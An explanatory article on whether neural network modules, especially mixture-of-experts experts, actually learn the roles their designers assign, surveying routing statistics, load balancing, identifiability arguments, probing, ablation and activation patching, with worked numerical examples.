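# Whether modules built for a stated purpose actually learn that purpose

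## What does it mean to build a module for a purpose?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training sets through many small corrections. Designers usually split a large network into parts and name each part for a job, such as encoder, memory, planner or expert. Training then determines what each part computes, and the names don't affect training.

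The language model gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025, has 32 parallel sub-networks, called experts, in each layer. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) picked one at random, Expert 2 in layer 12, and looked for the internal features that best predict when the model sends text to it. A second language model then described those features. According to its descriptions, Expert 2 receives words for bruises and blisters; punctuation in code, mathematics and legal citations; the last fragments of brand names; and names of electronic components such as diodes and resistors. Nothing on this list resembles a field of expertise, though the descriptions are rough. When another model used such descriptions to predict which text reaches which expert, its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.49.

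A *module* is a part of a network with its own parameters that the designer has set apart from the rest. Its *assigned role* is the job the designer states or expects it to do, and its *learned function* is what it does in the trained network, as shown by measurement. The two can differ because the usual training method, *end-to-end training*, adjusts all modules together to reduce the error of the final output and gives no module its own training signal.

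Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, imagines a network laid out like a brain, with modules for vision, language, memory, planning and movement. He writes that the roles reflect the designer's intention, but "these roles are not assigned formally to the modules", and nothing makes a module learn its role and only that role. He adds that it is hard to check what a module has learned, because a large network is close to a black box. End-to-end training is still popular, and for good reasons, since every correction serves the final goal and nobody has to invent an extra objective for each part.

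### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

The most widely used modular design today is the *mixture of experts* (MoE), which has become standard in large language models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, $x$. In an ordinary model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. An MoE layer has $N$ such networks side by side, called experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$, and a small learned *router* that picks a few of them for each token.

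In the form that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) give in *Switch Transformers*, the router multiplies $x$ by a matrix of weights $W_r$, which yields a list of scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$, one per expert. A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_N}}$$

The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the largest $p_i$, a set written $\mathcal{T}$, and runs only those. Its output is their weighted sum:

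$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Take four experts, $k = 2$, and a token with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Expert | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Softmax | Runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 | no |
| 4 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 | no |

If expert 1 returns (1, 0) and expert 2 returns (0, 2), the layer's output is 0.644 × (1, 0) + 0.237 × (0, 2) = (0.644, 0.474). An earlier version, in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), applies the softmax to only the top two scores, so the weights become 0.731 and 0.269. Either way, the layer stores the parameters of four experts but runs only two.

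Experts 3 and 4 did not run, so they learn nothing from this token. This is the source of a well-known failure called *collapse*, in which an expert that happens to do well early receives more tokens, improves faster, and so receives still more. Shazeer and colleagues measured the effect in a language model with 256 experts, four of them active per token. Without any countermeasure, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load, or more than a quarter of all tokens, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 39.8. With a penalty on uneven use, perplexity fell to about 35.6, and the busiest expert carried between 1.07 and 1.47 times the average load.

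Such a penalty is one form of *load balancing*. Fedus and colleagues, whose layers use $k = 1$, add this term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \alpha \cdot N \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \cdot P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it, and $\alpha$ is a small constant, 0.01 in their work. With four experts in even use, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals 1/4, the sum is 1/4, and the penalty is 0.01. If all tokens go to expert 1 and the average probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.028. Gradient descent cannot act on $f_i$ because it changes in jumps, so the penalty adjusts the router only through $P_i$, and it pushes down hardest on the probability of the expert with the most tokens.

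The penalty depends only on how evenly the tokens and the router's probabilities are spread over the experts. A layer could send all mathematics to expert 1 or divide it among all four, and the penalty would be equally small as long as the overall spread was the same. Balancing may even split subjects up because, as Lasy and colleagues argue, a small batch of training text often comes mostly from a few fields, and the penalty still pushes the router to spread it over all the experts.

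Newer models often balance the load across experts without the extra loss term. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) argues that this penalty adds its own gradients, which can hurt the model's main task. It instead adds a bias to each expert's score, which influences which experts are chosen but isn't trained by gradient descent. This gave better performance and better balance in models of one and three billion parameters. According to a review, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 and other models use this kind of bias. Like the penalty, the bias regulates how many tokens each expert gets but doesn't specify which ones.

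### Who assigned the experts their subjects?

The word "expert" is older than language models, and it did once stand for a hope about the division of labour. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, started from a practical trouble: when one network learns several subtasks, the corrections for one subtask disturb the others. Separate experts would keep the corrections apart. But if the system blends the experts' answers and trains on the error of the blend, each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave, and many experts end up working on every case. So they changed the error function. For a training case with correct answer $d$, expert outputs $o_i$ and router probabilities $p_i$, the simpler of their two versions is

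$$E = \sum_i p_i \, \lVert d - o_i \rVert^2$$

Each expert now has to produce the whole answer. Its responsibility for a case increases if it does better than the weighted average on that case, and decreases if it does worse.

They tried the method (with a refined version of this error) on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers. The vowels form two pairs that are easy to confuse, and nobody told any expert which pair to handle. In the run that the paper traces, one expert took one pair and two experts shared the other. The mixtures reached the same final accuracy as ordinary networks of similar size in about half as many passes through the data. The division of labour followed a grouping already in the data, not the number of experts the designers had supplied. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended up with almost none of the work. Jordan and Jacobs (1991),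 in *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, extended the idea with a system whose competing networks split the input space into regions, and those regions into smaller ones.

By 2017 the aim had changed to capacity. Shazeer and colleagues built layers with thousands of experts to add parameters without a matching rise in computation. They also reported that experts became "highly specialized based on syntax and semantics". In a translation model with 2,048 experts, one responded to "a" in phrases such as "plays a central role", and another to words for speed. These examples cover only a handful of experts, and only the inputs for which the router gave each expert the greatest weight, so they do not show the full range of what an expert handles. Fedus and colleagues name no subjects for their experts, and their guiding principle is to maximise the number of parameters in a simple and efficient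 way.

The idea that a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has an expert for medicine or for mathematics is mostly an interpretation that commentators added later. Lasy and colleagues trace it to researchers who hoped that routing would make models easier to interpret. Developers do monitor specialisation, but Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that their reason is mainly practical, since experts that all learn the same thing waste capacity. Some designers do state roles. DeepSeekMoE has shared experts, which process every token and are meant to hold common knowledge, and neural module networks have modules named for steps of reasoning. The meaning of a negative result depends on whether the designers stated the role. If the experts of an ordinary MoE model do not divide the work by subject, the outside interpretation was wrong but the design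 may be working exactly as planned, whereas a module built to find objects has failed at its intended purpose if it does not find them.

### Why a name does not bind

Suppose a network consists of a module $h$ followed by a module $g$, so that its output for an input $x$ is $g(h(x))$. End-to-end training compares that output with the correct answer, and the two modules affect the loss only through their combination. Now take any invertible transformation $T$, that is, any change to the intermediate result that a second step can undo exactly. Replace $h$ by $h' = T \circ h$ ("first $h$, then $T$") and $g$ by $g' = g \circ T^{-1}$ ("first undo $T$, then $g$"). Then

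$$g'(h'(x)) = g(T^{-1}(T(h(x)))) = g(h(x))$$

for every input. The loss is the same to the last digit.

Suppose the inputs are pictures of rectangles and the task is to give the perimeter. The designer intends $h$ to measure width and height, and $g$ to do the arithmetic, $g(u, v) = 2u + 2v$. For a 3 by 5 rectangle, $h$ returns (3, 5) and $g$ returns 16. Let $T$ turn $(u, v)$ into $(u + v,\ u - v)$. The new first module returns (8, −2), and the new second module doubles its first input, so $g'(8, -2) = 16$. The addition has moved from the arithmetic module into the measuring module. If the data mislabeled this perimeter as 15, both versions would be off by exactly 1. Because their outputs always match, no amount of training or test data about perimeters can distinguish them.

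Some transformations are harmless. If $h$ reports height before width, or uses centimetres instead of inches, and $g$ converts back, each module still does its own job in different notation. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They count a pair of modules as having the intended meaning if the intermediate concepts match the true ones up to reordering and relabelling, and the second module undoes the change. The sum-and-difference version fails that test because neither of its numbers is a width or a height.

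The argument holds only if the modules are flexible enough to absorb the change. Here $h$ must be able to compute a sum and a difference, and $g$ must be able to work from them. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the changes that common components can absorb exactly. Two consecutive linear layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ can absorb any invertible matrix $T$, because $(W_2 T^{-1})(T W_1) = W_2 W_1$. With a tanh function between the layers, they can exactly absorb only sign flips and reordering of units. With a ReLU function, they can exactly absorb only positive rescaling and reordering. Neither set of changes mixes the content of different units. But modules in modern networks usually have several layers, and if one module ends in a linear layer and the next begins with one, they can again absorb any invertible linear mixture. The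 attention mechanism of language models has the same freedom between two of its weight matrices.

Fixing one module by hand limits what the others can learn, but doesn't always ensure that they learn their intended purpose. Bortolotti and colleagues study a task in which a network sees two handwritten digits and must determine whether their sum is odd or even. A learned module reads the digits, and a fixed rule adds them and checks parity. The system can get every answer right even if the module reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. With only the digits 0 to 3, 32 ways of reading them always give the correct parity: 16 keep even digits even and odd digits odd, and 16 swap the two. Only one of the 32 reads every digit correctly. In their experiments with all ten digits, a system with the fixed rule had an F1 score of 0.99 on the final answers and 0.43 on the digits. With a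 learned rule, the scores were 0.99 and 0.07. The digit scores were calculated after relabelling the module's outputs to match the true digits as closely as possible.

Whether a module learns its purpose depends heavily on the task. If the network must output the sum itself, two copies of the same digit $a$ have the sum $2a$, so the module that reads the digits must report $a$. Bortolotti and colleagues list this task as provably free of such shortcuts, and the system with the fixed rule scored 0.99 on the digits there as well. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes the gaps to symmetries in the constraints that the labels impose. It works through a small addition problem with eight possible mappings from inputs to concepts, any of which training may produce.

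So the loss does not always determine how the modules divide the work. The starting weights, the architecture and the tendencies of gradient descent still make some solutions more likely than others. In the parity experiments, the more likely solutions were mostly simpler than the intended ones, with several digits merged into one.

### Three strengths of assignment

Designers can tie a module to its role more or less strongly. In the weakest form, *label only*, they call a module a "planner" in the diagram but give it the same kind of network, the same inputs and the same training as its neighbours, so renaming it would not change the trained system.

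A *structural hint* is something in the architecture or training schedule that makes the intended role easier to learn than the alternatives. For example, a module meant for planning may update more slowly than the rest, or a module meant for vision may be the only one that receives the image. The sparse routing of an MoE layer is also a hint, but a vague one, because it encourages the experts to differ without specifying how. Some hints include a *structural guarantee*, a fact that holds whatever the weights are. For instance, a module with no connection from the camera can't receive the image directly. This limits the information available to the module but doesn't determine how the module uses it.

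Dividing a network into modules can be a weak hint about how to divide its task. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), Béna and Goodman built two sub-networks of 100 neurons, showed each its own handwritten digit, and trained the pair to output one digit or the other depending on whether the two had the same parity. Each side needs only the parity of the other's digit, so the natural division is for each to recognise its own. They varied the number of links between the sides from one in each direction to all 10,000. By two of their three measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1 per cent of the possible links existed. By the third, it began to rise with more links present, but not substantially until about 11 per cent. A network that lacked more than four fifths of its possible cross-links could still show little or no specialisation. The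 setting is tiny and artificial, but it was built to favour the expected division, which makes the result more telling.

The strongest way to build a module for a purpose is to give it *its own training signal*, a part of the loss or a separate stage of training that rewards it for doing its job. Jacobs and colleagues mention an earlier system, by Hampshire and Waibel, that trained each expert separately on a subtask fixed in advance. Such a signal can require very few labels. In an example from *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), a network that sees pairs of digits labelled only with their sum could read every pair that adds up to 10 as 8 and 2, but one labelled image of each digit is enough to single out the correct reading.

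A training signal aimed at one module constrains only that module, and only the quantity the signal targets. Load balancing, for example, controls an expert's share of the tokens but not what those tokens are about. Bortolotti and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a digit reader and a learned parity rule on pairs that never had an even digit before an odd one, then tested them on pairs that did. With no extra signal, the system scored 0.01 on the new pairs. Labels for every digit raised the score only to 0.40, because the rule module could still learn something that worked only on the training pairs. Adding direct training of the rule raised it to 0.97. Even then, the rule module averaged only 0.69 when tested by itself on correct digits from the new pairs, and its score varied widely from run to run.

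## How can one test whether a module does its assigned job?

Different divisions of labour among modules can produce identical outputs, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out what each module does. They can tally which inputs reach a module, try to read information from its internal state, compare its output with a known correct one, remove it, or swap its output for another. These tests are listed roughly from weakest to strongest evidence.

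### Which inputs reach the module

With a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can run text on known subjects through the network and record the router's choices. An expert's *routing share* for a subject is the fraction of that subject's tokens that the router sends to it. A busy expert has a high share for every subject, so *lift* is a better measure of preference:

$$\text{lift}(i, s) = \frac{\text{share of subject } s \text{ among the tokens of expert } i}{\text{share of subject } s \text{ in the corpus}}$$

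If law makes up 5 per cent of the corpus and 25 per cent of an expert's tokens, the expert's lift for law is 5. A lift of 1 means no preference. Three quarters of this expert's tokens still come from other subjects.

To see whether two subjects use different experts, take the set $A$ of experts with the highest lift for one subject and the set $B$ for the other, and compute their Jaccard overlap:

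$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap between two sets runs from 0 if they share nothing to 1 if they are identical. Two sets of 16 experts that share one member contain 31 different experts between them, so their overlap is 1/31, or about 0.03.

These figures describe the router and are weak evidence about what the experts do. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that an expert may receive a token but return a vector near zero, which barely changes the model's prediction. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether routing and activity statistics predict the effect of removing an expert. At each of 200 positions in a text, they compared the harm to next-token prediction from removing the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic with the harm from removing the one that ranked lowest.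 They tried four statistics, including how often the router uses an expert, at five layers in each of three models. The statistic did not reliably predict the harm in any of the 60 combinations. Lift was not among the four, but it comes from the same kind of count. One reason the statistics failed is redundancy. In the early and middle layers of one model, OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

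### What one can read out of it

A *probe* is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a module's internal activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe can fail either because the information is absent or because the probe is too simple to extract it.

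A probe can also score well because of its own training rather than what the network has learned. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a safeguard called a control task, which a probe can solve only by memorising. If the probe does as well on the control task as on the real one, its score is no evidence about the network. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe for the colours of objects did no better than the control probe. The colour probe had the right answer among its ten best guesses at least 82 per cent of the time in all six models, but there were only about eight colours to choose from.

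Even a sound probe shows only that information is present. In the earlier example, a module that should measure a rectangle's width and height returns their sum and difference instead. Adding the two outputs and halving the result gives the width, so a linear probe for width would score perfectly even though the module has taken over part of the arithmetic.

The network may also not use the information a probe finds. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They broke the model's internal state into thousands of features and picked out those that the probe weighted most. Removing the ones that also strongly influenced the model's answer flipped that answer between "True" and "False" on 13 to 27 per cent of statements. Removing an equal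 number of features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6 per cent of answers, compared with 1 per cent for random features.

When a module's assigned role specifies an exact output, one can test the module without a probe by comparing its output with a correct one made by people. This test of module-wise faithfulness showed that the digit reader scored 0.43 inside a system with a final score of 0.99. A "planner" or a "maths expert" usually has no agreed correct output to compare with. Even when a module's output is correct, the test doesn't prove that later modules use it.

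### What breaks when one removes it

An ablation switches a module off and measures what the network can no longer do. Researchers may set the module's output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its output on some unrelated input. In an MoE model, they may also block the router from selecting a particular expert, so other experts take its place.

Let $\Delta_t$ be the drop in performance on task $t$, and let $a$ be the module's assigned task. A simple selectivity ratio compares the worst damage elsewhere with the damage to the assigned task:

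$$r = \frac{\max_{t \neq a} \Delta_t}{\Delta_a}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the ablation harms no other task, and a ratio of 1 means that it harms some other task as much as the assigned one. There is no natural cut-off, but *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) uses one third. The ratio means little when $\Delta_a$ is close to zero.

A low ratio may just mean that any damage impairs the assigned task. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries and address it by looking for a *double dissociation*. As *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains, damage to area A must impair function 1 but not function 2, and damage to area B must do the reverse. In the standard example, injury to Broca's area impairs speech production, and injury to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

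Here is an invented case with two modules, A for arithmetic and B for translation. The figures are scores out of 100.

| Network | Arithmetic | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 80 |
| Without A | 50 | 76 |
| Without B | 87 | 40 |

Removing module A lowers the arithmetic score by 40 points and the translation score by 4, a ratio of 0.10. Removing module B lowers the translation score by 40 points and the arithmetic score by only 3, a ratio of 0.075. Arithmetic being easier to disrupt in general could explain the first result but not the second.

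The result still doesn't show that A does arithmetic, because A might only recognise digits, which translation rarely needs. Double dissociations can even appear when no part of a network is devoted to either task. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that Plaut built in 1995 to map written words to meanings. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones, so the network relied more on its recurrent connections to process them and less on its feed-forward connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections hurt performance more on abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections hurt it more on concrete words. The network had no separate module for either kind of word, although the usual reasoning would infer one for each. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* adds that chance can produce such patterns in a network with a single mechanism, as the tails of an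 ordinary bell curve. The risk is greatest when researchers damage many parts and report the most striking pair, so it helps to choose the modules and tasks beforehand.

### Comparing with random modules

Routing and ablation can give opposite impressions. In another invented example, a researcher finds the 16 experts with the highest lift for maths and the 16 with the highest lift for law, then removes each group in turn.

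| Group removed | Lift for maths | Lift for law | Points lost in maths | Points lost in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths experts | 4.0 | 0.8 | 12 | 10 |
| Law experts | 0.7 | 5.0 | 5 | 4 |

Neither the maths experts nor the law experts are specific to their subject, although their lifts make them look specialised. The selectivity ratio is 10/12, or 0.83, for the maths experts and 5/4, or 1.25, for the law experts.

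The researcher then removes 16 experts at random, and repeats this 20 times with different draws. The average loss is 5 points in maths and 4 in law, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each. A common threshold is the average plus two standard deviations, which here is 9 points in maths and 8 in law. Removing the maths experts causes losses above the threshold in both subjects, so they matter more than most groups of their size, but they matter nearly as much to law as to maths. Removing the law experts does no more harm than removing 16 random experts, so the 4 points lost in law are no evidence that these experts have a role in law.

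*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned this comparison into a formal test for circuits, small subnetworks that researchers hold responsible for a task. A circuit passes if removing it changes the model's behaviour more than removing a random subnetwork does at least 90 per cent of the time. All four circuits found in trained models passed when the random subnetworks came from the rest of the model, but one failed when they could include parts of the circuit itself. Shi and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether the rest of the model still had any information relevant to the task once the circuit was removed. Two circuits built by hand passed this test, but only one of the four from trained models did.

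Removing a module can also do more harm than removing random parts, even if the module isn't specific to its task. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) studied the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, which move information between tokens. Huang used half the examples of a word-copying task to find the five heads whose removal did the most harm, then measured the harm on the other half. Removing these five did an average of 0.412 nats of harm, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random sets did as much. But removing the five heads also harmed arithmetic. The extra harm to copying was 0.139 nats, which about 8 per cent of random sets matched. In a larger rerun it fell to 0.056 nats, which about 27 per cent matched. The five heads are clearly important for copying, but the evidence that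 they are specific to it is weak.

Huang also found a mistake in existing ablation code. The code zeroed part of the layer's output after the layer had mixed the contributions of all the heads, so it didn't remove any single head. The faulty and corrected methods had no heads in common in their top five.

### Damage from the removal itself

Setting an output to zero can put the rest of the network into a state that never occurred in training, which may cause some of the damage. Replacing the output with its average doesn't always avoid this problem. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle and whose average is the centre, a point they never reach. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three popular ways of altering internal states and found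 that all three pushed the states away from their natural range.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends averaging by arguing that unnatural states should hurt performance much more often than they help. The researchers switch off everything outside a proposed circuit and check that the circuit still does the task, so extra damage counts against their claim. This defence doesn't apply when a researcher removes a module and treats the damage as evidence of its role, because any extra damage would then add to the apparent evidence.

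Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found that most of the damage from ablating a block came from the size and location of the resulting disturbance to the network's internal state, whatever the block had computed. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. In its smallest version, replacing one block's output with its average lowered accuracy by an average of 0.49 percentage points for attention blocks and 0.18 for Mamba blocks. Taken alone, that gap suggests that attention contributes more. As a control, Kousar and Zia added a disturbance of the same size at the same place, but with its values shuffled. This did almost the same damage, with an average difference of 0.016 points over all 12 blocks and an interval that included zero.

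The same check on an attention-only model, DeiT-Small, showed clear differences in seven of 12 layers, so the check can detect the effect of a block's content. MambaVision's blocks also do little damage, which leaves less room for a difference. In proportion to the damage, content mattered about as much in MambaVision as in Swin-T, another attention-only model.

### Backups that hide a role

Removing one module at a time can also understate what modules do. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the six separate losses. Applying shuffled disturbances to all six blocks, aligned with one another as the real ones were, lowered accuracy by only 7.8 points.

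Mueller uses an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle still breaks if only one of the rocks is removed, so a test that removes one cause at a time would find no effect from either. In a variant, Billy's rock matters only if Suzy's misses. Researchers have found this second pattern in language models, where "backup" heads take over when others are removed. Mueller adds that nobody had yet shown the first pattern in large language models, where the effects of similar components usually add up, so that each has a measurable effect.

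A module may also influence the next one without affecting the answer. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Measuring a module's effect on the parts that receive its output, as well as on the final result, can detect this kind of influence.

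Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They gradually weakened the main internal signal in four language models that were judging statements true or false, and measured how the contributions of other components changed. If a backup switched on, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. The contributions of 68 of the 81 components instead followed a roughly straight line, and 52 of those components worked against the main signal. These 52 already oppose the signal in the intact model, and their opposition shrinks as the signal weakens, which looks like repair. Ahmad and colleagues selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Their account also implies that setting the signal to zero, replacing it with its average and substituting its value from another input remove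 different amounts of it, so results from these methods are not directly comparable.

### Corpus, metric and threshold

The choice of how to measure damage can determine an ablation's result in advance. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. Measured by accuracy, removing any head would have seemed harmless to arithmetic, and every head would have looked perfectly selective for copying. Huang instead used the probability of the correct answer, which could still fall. Two measures can also disagree. Removing the last attention block of the smallest MambaVision lowered its accuracy but raised, on average, the probability it assigned to the right answer.

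A narrow corpus can make different modules look alike. Mueller imagines one component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, both of which help predict the names of countries. On text about countries, the two would seem to have the same role. Using too few random draws can also make estimates unreliable. Kousar and Zia estimated the content effect of one Swin-T block at 1.65 points with a single shuffle, but at 0.32 with ten.

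Thresholds matter most for borderline cases. With a cut-off of one third, a module with a ratio of 0.33 counts as selective and one with 0.34 does not, though no experiment of ordinary size could detect the difference. Salomone and colleagues found that their verdicts on several groups of experts changed with the corpus, the metric or the statistical threshold. A claim that a module is selective should therefore hold on a second corpus and a second metric, with the threshold fixed in advance.

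### What happens when one replaces its output

Mueller recommends activating modules as well as ablating them. Ablation can miss a module's role if a backup takes over, but activating the module where it is normally inactive may still produce the behaviour. A more precise version is *activation patching*. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the module's output, then runs the network on a target input and replaces the module's output with the recorded one. If the final answer moves towards the source input's answer, the module's output influences the answer, and the direction of the change gives some evidence of what information the output carries.

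Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested an image network that counts shapes. They took a picture of two shapes, made a copy with one erased, and swapped the internal representation of the remaining shape between the two pictures. In the middle layers, moving it from the two-shape picture to the one-shape picture changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. The shape was identical in both pictures, so its representation must have carried information about the rest of the picture, although probes could recover the count from such representations only weakly. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90 per cent accurate, but swapping the same representations no longer changed the answer.

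Patching also has limits. In one test, the source picture had three shapes and the target had one. Moving the representation of the shape they shared raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so a representation can influence the count without containing the right number. Swapping a module's whole output also transfers any information in it that falls outside the module's assigned role.

Swapping only part of a module's output reveals more than swapping all of it. In the example of the two rectangle modules, let the target be a 3 by 5 rectangle and the source a 4 by 7 one. If a module outputs width and height, replacing the target's first number with the source's gives a 4 by 5 rectangle, and the network should output a perimeter of 18. The module that outputs sum and difference gives 8 and −2 for the target and 11 and −3 for the source. Replacing its first number makes the network output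 22, which shows that the module doesn't output width and height, even though both versions give the right perimeter for every rectangle. Swapping the whole output would give 22 in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish the modules. The partial swap is possible only because the assigned role specifies what each number should mean, and few designers state a role that precisely.

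## When the right division of labour is known, do modules find it?

With most data, nobody knows the correct division of labour, so a researcher who finds no clear roles can't tell whether the modules failed to learn them or there were none to learn. Artificial tasks remove this problem. The experimenter writes the rules behind the data and knows which rule produced each example, so they can say exactly what perfect specialisation would look like.

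### One module for each rule

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models on data of this kind. In the simplest version, an example consists of two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ that names one of $R$ equally common rules. The correct output is

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

with randomly drawn coefficients for each rule. If rule 1 has coefficients 2 and −1 and rule 2 has 0.5 and 3, then the inputs 1 and 2 give 0 under rule 1 and 6.5 under rule 2. Two further versions use sequences. In one, the rule determines which other positions the network must look up and how to combine what it finds there, which suits modules made of attention. In the other, the rule determines how a running state changes, which suits recurrent modules.

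The four systems compared have roughly equal numbers of parameters. Three of them are modular, with as many modules as there are rules, and their output is a weighted sum of the modules' outputs, $\hat{y} = \sum_m p_m \hat{y}_m$. These three systems differ in what sets the weights $p_m$.

| System | What sets the weights |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing: one large network does everything |
| Modular | Scores that the modules compute from the numbers and the rule label |
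| Modular-op | A router that sees only the rule label |
| GT-Modular | The experimenters, who assign one module to each rule |

Given enough capacity, each system can compute everything that the systems below it in the table can. All of them can therefore implement the perfect division, so if a modular system doesn't learn it, the cause is its training.

Mittal and colleagues measure collapse and specialisation separately. One of their two collapse measures looks at the least used module, where $p(m)$ is module $m$'s average share of the work:

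$$C = 1 - R \cdot \min_m p(m)$$

One of their three specialisation measures uses the mutual information $I$ between rules and modules, which is the amount that knowing the rule tells one about which module is active:

$$S = 1 - \frac{I}{\log R}$$

Lower is better for both. With four rules and four modules, three simple cases come out as follows.

| Division of labour | $C$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 |
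| One module handles two rules and another is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, all the modules are used but none has a specific role, so one measure isn't enough. The remaining measures are the average underuse across modules, the distance from the nearest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules, and how well the modules' shares follow the rules' shares when some rules become rarer.

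The tests covered 2 to 32 rules, five model sizes, and both numerical and yes-or-no outputs. GT-Modular won most comparisons and learned faster. The ordinary modular system usually beat the monolithic one, but often only by a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic network did about as well or better. As the number of rules grew, perfect specialisation became more valuable, but the ordinary modular system showed more collapse and poorer specialisation.

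Hiding the numbers from the router reduced collapse and slightly improved specialisation, so part of the ordinary system's problem was that it routed on irrelevant information. But Modular-op still fell well short of GT-Modular, although its router only had to match each label to a different module. A likely reason is that every module also receives the rule label, so a single module can learn two rules and apply whichever one the label indicates. Nothing in the loss discourages this.

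Specialisation may account for only part of GT-Modular's lead. GT-Modular's assignments are also correct from the first step, so no module trains on examples that will later go to another module.

### How collapse reinforces itself

The weighted sum also explains why a small early advantage tends to grow. Write $L$ for the error, $\theta_m$ for the parameters of module $m$, and $s_m$ for its score before the softmax. The corrections are proportional to

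$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_m} = p_m \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}} \, \frac{\partial \hat{y}_m}{\partial \theta_m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_m} = p_m \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}} \, (\hat{y}_m - \hat{y})$$

The updates to a module and to its score both contain the factor $p_m$, the module's weight in the blend. A module with a large weight learns faster, and once its output is better than the blend, its score rises too. A module whose weight is near zero barely learns, so it has little chance to catch up.

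Suppose the correct output is always 1 and two modules, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, both start by returning 0. With the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \hat{y})^2$ and a step size of 0.5, the first correction moves their outputs to 0.3 and 0.2. The blend is now 0.26. Module 1 is closer to the target than the blend and module 2 is further away, so the next correction raises module 1's score and lowers module 2's.

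Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, broke this loop by first assigning every training example to modules at random, then alternating between choosing modules and training them.

1. For a small batch of examples, the router proposes several choices of module. Each example keeps its old assignment unless one of the proposals scores better, where the score combines how well the chosen modules predict the answer with how probable the router finds the choice.
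2. With the assignments held fixed, the modules train on the examples assigned to them and the router learns to predict the assignments. This step must include many corrections.

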